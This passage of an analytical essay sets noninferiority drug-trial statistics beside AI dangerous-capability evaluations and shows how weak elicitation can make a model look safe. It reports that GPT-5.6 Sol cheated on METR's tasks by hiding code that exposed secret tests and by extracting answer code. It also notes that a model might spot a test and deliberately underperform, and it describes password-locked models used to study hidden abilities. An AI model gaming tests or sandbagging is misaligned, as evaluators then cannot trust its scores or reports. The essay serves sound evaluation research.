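Statisticians who accept most of these points still disagree about whether a trial should include a per-protocol analysis. Lynggaard (2024), who works for Novo Nordisk, presented the case against it for an industry working group in *Non-inferiority and the Estimand Framework*. Lynggaard argues that an estimand is the true effect investigators are trying to measure, so it makes no sense to call one "conservative". On this view, investigators should decide which effect matters and estimate it well. They can add supplementary estimands that answer a useful question, but they should not define two main estimands merely to recreate the old pair of analyses or to feel surer of the result.

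Lynggaard also quotes E9(R1)'s statement that a per-protocol analysis may not estimate any relevant estimand. The patients who follow the protocol in one group differ from those who follow it in the other, so comparing them may not measure any treatment effect.

Others, including the CONSORT group, still see value in a second analysis. Mo and colleagues recommend an adjusted per-protocol analysis, with weighting, whenever investigators expect at least 5% of patients not to adhere. It can be the main analysis if the question is the effect of taking the treatment, or a supplement if the question is the effect of assigning it. A European guideline on diabetes trials, which Lynggaard cites, says a supplementary estimand will probably be needed to deal with protocol violations.

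The two sides agree more than they appear to, because a weighted per-protocol analysis is meant to estimate a hypothetical estimand. They still disagree about the unadjusted per-protocol analysis. It works when patients depart from the protocol at random, but investigators can't tell from the results whether they did, so it is a poor substitute for a weighted analysis.

Trialists have been slow to act on this argument. Of the 38 trials with more than 10% nonadherence in the survey by Mo and colleagues, 15 reported only unadjusted intention-to-treat or per-protocol estimates, and 17 adjusted a per-protocol estimate for differences between patients.

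### Limits set before the trial starts

All these methods work better when fewer patients leave the trial. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming has argued that a protocol should set in advance a target and a minimum acceptable level for measures such as adherence and retention. Those overseeing the trial can then intervene while there is still time, for example by helping a clinic that is losing patients, and cannot decide afterwards that whatever happened was good enough.

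The 611-event trial gives an idea of how strict such limits would need to be. If the drug's true ratio is 1.3, its harm ends when patients stop, and the patients who stop are at average risk, the false-pass rate depends on how much time the drug group spends off the drug:

| Share of time off the drug | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 32.5%, as in TRAVERSE | 16% |
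| 40%, about the share in PRECISION | 22% |

Limiting the share of patients who stop the drug to 10% keeps the error near 5%, but few long trials could meet that limit. Patients are entitled to stop a drug that makes them feel ill, and a company under pressure to meet the limit might enrol only people who tolerate the drug well, who may also be less likely to suffer its harms. A strict limit on lost follow-up is easier to defend. Patients who stop the drug can still answer a phone call or let investigators see their hospital records, so their events stay in the intention-to-treat analysis. Unseen events are also much less likely to overturn a finding of noninferiority when little follow-up is missing, as the earlier tipping-point calculation showed.

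A limit on adherence also requires a reliable way to measure it. Of the 74 trials with prolonged treatment in the survey by Mo and colleagues, 55 measured adherence, most often with pill counts or patients' diaries. Pill counts can be wrong because patients can throw pills away before a clinic visit. Mo and colleagues suggest containers that record each opening, and blood tests for drugs that stay in the body long enough. They also recommend a pilot study to learn why patients depart from their assigned treatment, so that the main trial can record those reasons from the start, and they recommend simulating the expected departures when calculating sample size.

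They advise against counting every lapse equally. Missing one or two doses in a week-long course of an antibiotic might not matter, while a patient with a metal heart valve who misses a few doses of a blood thinner could have a stroke. A limit on lapses therefore has to specify which ones count, and the investigators have to decide this before anyone knows which definition would help the drug pass.

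## Weak elicitation in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

A safety trial can hide a drug's harm if patients don't take the drug. Companies that build AI models face a similar problem when they test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A dangerous model can look safe if the testers bring out only part of what it can do.

Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as limits on who may use the model. If a model scores below the threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards, so a low score has the same effect as a low hazard ratio in a noninferiority trial. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further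 training. A vague prompt, a missing tool or a single short attempt lowers the score and makes testers more likely to place the model below the threshold.

### A test with 100 tasks

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and sets the threshold at solving half of them. The developer treats the model as below the threshold if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is under 50%, which happens if the model solves 40 tasks or fewer. With good elicitation, a model that can solve exactly half of all such tasks would score 40 or fewer by chance about 3% of the time.

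The table shows what happens to the same model when weak elicitation costs it some of the tasks it could have solved.

| Share of solvable tasks lost | Expected score | Chance of a false pass, 100 tasks | Chance of a false pass, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 45% | 18% | 52% |
| 20% | 40% | 54% | 98% |
| 30% | 35% | 88% | Over 99% |

A longer test makes the error more likely, just as a larger trial does when dilution is present.

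A confidence interval does not show whether weak elicitation lowered a model's score. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks has an interval of about 30% to 50%, which shows how much the score might change with a different set of similar tasks and the same prompts, tools and limits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated the uncertainty in one set of its hacking results by redrawing tasks and runs at random 1,000 times. Every run had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes), so the redrawn results could not show how a higher limit would have affected the scores.

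Too few attempts can also hide a capability. If a model solves a task one time in five, a test with a single attempt records a failure 80% of the time. A criminal who makes ten independent attempts using the same model succeeds at least once about 89% of the time, and a hacker can usually tell which attempt worked.

### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

AISI has since reported, in *More compute, more capability*, that about 8% of the tasks in its hacking suite were solved only when the limit reached 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because an earlier AISI account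 gives 12 hours as the length of the longest task in the suite.

AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A drug trial can miss a harm in the same way if the harm starts after a year and many patients stop taking the drug before then.

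In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried higher limits on five public tests with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and also let each model submit many answers to the same task. These tests don't measure dangerous abilities, but the results show how much testing conditions can matter.

| Test | Usual token limit | Higher limit | Points gained from the higher limit | Points gained from repeated answers |
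|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

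The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added together. The average gain on FrontierMath is based on only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models.

The last column is also an upper estimate for many real uses, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone trying to break into a network learns at once whether an attempt worked, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may wait days to learn that a step went wrong.

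Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones, so tests with small budgets tend to underestimate newer models most. In a drug trial, the equivalent would be dilution that did the most to hide the harm of the most harmful drugs. Small budgets also distort the trend that developers and regulators watch. AISI estimates that progress in hacking ability over the past year looks about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, had already concluded that testers need large token budgets to find out what recent models can do.

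### When more effort adds little

A low score doesn't always mean that the testers did too little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran into the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Raising the limit substantially brought only a negligible improvement, because the model had been running out of tokens on tasks it could not do anyway.

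Other models do gain from a larger budget on the same exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rises with spending, but that on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, the most expensive runs did not necessarily score highest. The effect therefore depends on both the model and the task, so testers have to measure it each time.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Software settings can matter more than token limits. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives an unusually clean comparison of two ways of testing one model, though ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games that have no instructions and that ordinary people can solve.

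Both tests used a harness, the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations when they run out of space. Each harness ran at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

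| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart, and at low effort the gap is about 80 points. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. If this had been a test for a dangerous capability with a 50% threshold, the model would have scored below it at medium effort on the Standard harness, even though it could solve nearly every game.

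OpenAI had found a similar problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

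OpenAI looked for the fault because the low score surprised it and made its model look bad. A developer that wants to release a model has less reason to look for a fault in the harness after a low score on a danger test, because that score supports release. Likewise, a drug's sponsor has less reason to look for poor conduct in a noninferiority trial than in a superiority trial.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. That performance matters more in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a criminal can use those features too.

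### Further training

Testers can also train a model further on the kind of task they are testing. This could reveal an ability that prompts alone don't bring out, but it is hard to know whether the model had a hidden ability in the first place. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities deliberately. The researchers trained models to perform well on certain tasks only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password.

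A few high-quality worked examples were often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when they came from a narrower set of tasks. Without examples, rewarding good answers often worked too, but less reliably. The researchers acknowledge that naturally hidden abilities may behave differently, so the result doesn't show that a few examples would reveal everything a model can do.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

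Testers must also decide what to do when a model cheats, and that choice can change a result as much as the choice of analysis changes a trial's. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes in half of its attempts, so its horizons are not directly comparable with AISI's.

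GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one case, the model hid code in its submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Closest equivalent in a trial |
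|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Assume that patients lost to follow-up had no heart attacks |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Drop the lost patients from the analysis |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Assume that every lost patient had a heart attack |

The standard method's interval, 5 to 40 hours, includes neither of the other two estimates. Like an interval in a diluted trial, it accounts for chance but not for the choice of how to count.

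METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives the lowest figure and so favours a below-threshold verdict. This can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a success overstates honest ability, though finding such exploits is itself a skill that could matter in some dangerous uses. Leaving the attempts out made the interval so wide because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

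Publishing all three figures is good practice, for the same reason that regulators have wanted trial results both as assigned and as treated. But the rule that a drug must pass both analyses has no equivalent here. METR considered none of the three figures robust, yet still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

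That conclusion is plausible, since 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks and would have been an enormous jump. But the trend is weak evidence about whether a sudden jump occurred, which is one of the things a threshold test should catch. Part of the remaining evidence came from the developer, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cheating, much as better follow-up prevents missing data in a drug trial.

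### A randomised trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial can directly measure whether a model would help a person do something dangerous in a laboratory, which high scores on computer-based tests don't show. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

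The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

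Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). Because so few people succeeded, the researchers afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Both intervals include 2, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI doubles a novice's chance of success. If the uncertainty in the combined estimate follows a bell curve on the log scale, the chance that the true figure is 2 or more is roughly one in eight. If a doubling counts as substantial, the paper's statement that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is therefore too strong.

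The trial was designed to show that AI helps, and its failure to do so is weak evidence of safety, as in the invented trial with 100 events. AI would have failed a noninferiority trial with a margin of 2. At the internet group's 6.6% success rate, a trial would need about 620 people in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling if AI made no difference.

The planners had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

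### Adherence and dropout in the trial

Of the 153 participants, 128 (64 in each group) came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The other 25, or 16%, left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept everyone in their assigned group and counted those who left without finishing as failures. Restricting the analysis to the 128 changed the main result only slightly, from a ratio of 0.79 to 0.80.

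The cell-growing task shows the effect of dropout more clearly because many more people succeeded at it. With everyone included, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a gap of 13.6 percentage points that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap of 17.2 points (P = 0.025). The ratio of the two success rates rose only from 1.25 to 1.28, because counting dropouts as failures lowers both rates by a similar proportion, much as missing a similar share of events in each group would.

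Crossover was small. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

Weak use of the AI is a larger concern. Participants counted as engaged with their assigned tools if they had one recorded use during the trial or attended a training event. The analysis of the 128 therefore shows the effect of attending regularly, and it could include people who barely used the AI. Total use in the AI group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture to the AI, although they were doing practical laboratory work. Both analyses include people who made little use of the AI, so the two can agree even if weak use diluted the measured effect in both.

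There is some evidence against this explanation. People who used the AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, though the interval was wide (odds ratio 1.39, from 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know how to ask good questions or recognise a wrong answer, and that four hours of training before the trial may not have been enough. If so, the trial is fair evidence about untrained novices in mid-2025 but weak evidence about people who are better at using AI. The researchers also say that the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

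### What the rules require

Developers generally recognise the problem of weak elicitation in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, quotes one in which the developer promises further training, better prompts, and access to whichever tools and plugins will maximise performance. The policy also says that the effort should reflect the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The graders gave it 75% on this point and wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those people would have, and how much computing power it would spend on further training.

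The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to state-of-the-art elicitation in their risk evaluations. They must try to minimise the risk of drawing out too little of a model's ability, and at least match what realistic misusers could achieve. The code mentions computing budgets, tools, prompts and further training as ways to do this.

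Neither rule gives a number. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains why one is hard to set. Its standard is also the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but testers can always find some way to improve a model's score, so they have no natural stopping point. Making more effort than any attacker would is safe but probably wasteful, and the paper calls the right amount an open question.

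Testers could at least publish their testing conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's ability that omits these conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of computing budgets, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

### What could serve as assay sensitivity

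In a test of dangerous capabilities, the equivalent of assay sensitivity is evidence that the testers would have found a capability if the model had it. No single check provides this evidence, but several would help.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the token limit until a model stops solving harder tasks. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is too early to conclude that the model is below the threshold. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence, but it shows only that more tokens won't help under the same conditions. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual token limit, yet letting models submit repeated answers still improved results. No level of reasoning effort on the Standard harness brought GPT-6 Astra near the 98% it reached with the other harness.

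A model with a known hidden ability can serve as a positive control. Before testing a new model, a team could try to recover an ability that the control model shows only when given a password the team doesn't know. Failure would show that the team's methods are too weak, while success would be reassuring only for abilities hidden in a similar way. A model might also score low because it recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

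Evaluators can also check a test by running it on models of known strength. If two models score about the same on it but differ clearly under better conditions, the test isn't sensitive enough to rule out dangerous capabilities in a third. AISI found that the gap between newer and older models widens as the token limit rises, so a low limit makes it harder to tell a strong model from a weaker one.

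Trials with human participants could add a third group that gets help known to work, such as an experienced tutor. If tutoring greatly improved completion and AI did not, the lack of benefit from AI would be much more convincing. Such a group would be unethical in a heart-attack trial, but it is feasible when the tasks are harmless stand-ins. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the result on growing cells is a partial substitute. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, which shows that the trial could detect a benefit on that task, but nine completions of the whole sequence were too few to show the same for the sequence.

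### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

Most tests of dangerous capabilities have no randomised control group. They compare a model's score with a fixed threshold, so errors cannot cancel out between groups. If a trial misses a fifth of the heart attacks in both groups, the hazard ratio stays the same, but if weak elicitation makes a model fail a fifth of the tasks it could solve, its score falls by a fifth.

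Errors can also raise the score, for example when a model cheats without being caught or has seen the answers during training. A high score may also exaggerate the danger, because success on written questions doesn't guarantee success in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, even though such models do well on biology tests. So we can't assume that every danger test is biased towards making a model look safe, though weak elicitation on its own always pushes in that direction.

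Testers can run the same model under many conditions and measure directly how much each one matters, whereas doctors cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends taking a completed run and calculating what the score would have been with a smaller budget, so that the model and its actions are identical in both cases. This method cannot show what the score would have been with a larger budget. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget scores from runs with smaller budgets.

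The most important difference is that nobody knows the best score a model can achieve. In a drug trial, full adherence is the upper limit, and the investigators can measure how far patients fell short of it. That made it possible to estimate what the testosterone trial would have found if every man had kept using his gel. Testers cannot count the prompts and tools that nobody has tried, so they cannot correct a score in the same way.

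The upper limit can also change after the test. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, but someone may find a better way to use a model that is already on the market. The Google DeepMind paper warns that such a discovery could show that a developer released the model without sufficient safeguards. A model may therefore need retesting when better tools appear, even if the first verdict was correct for the tools available at the time.
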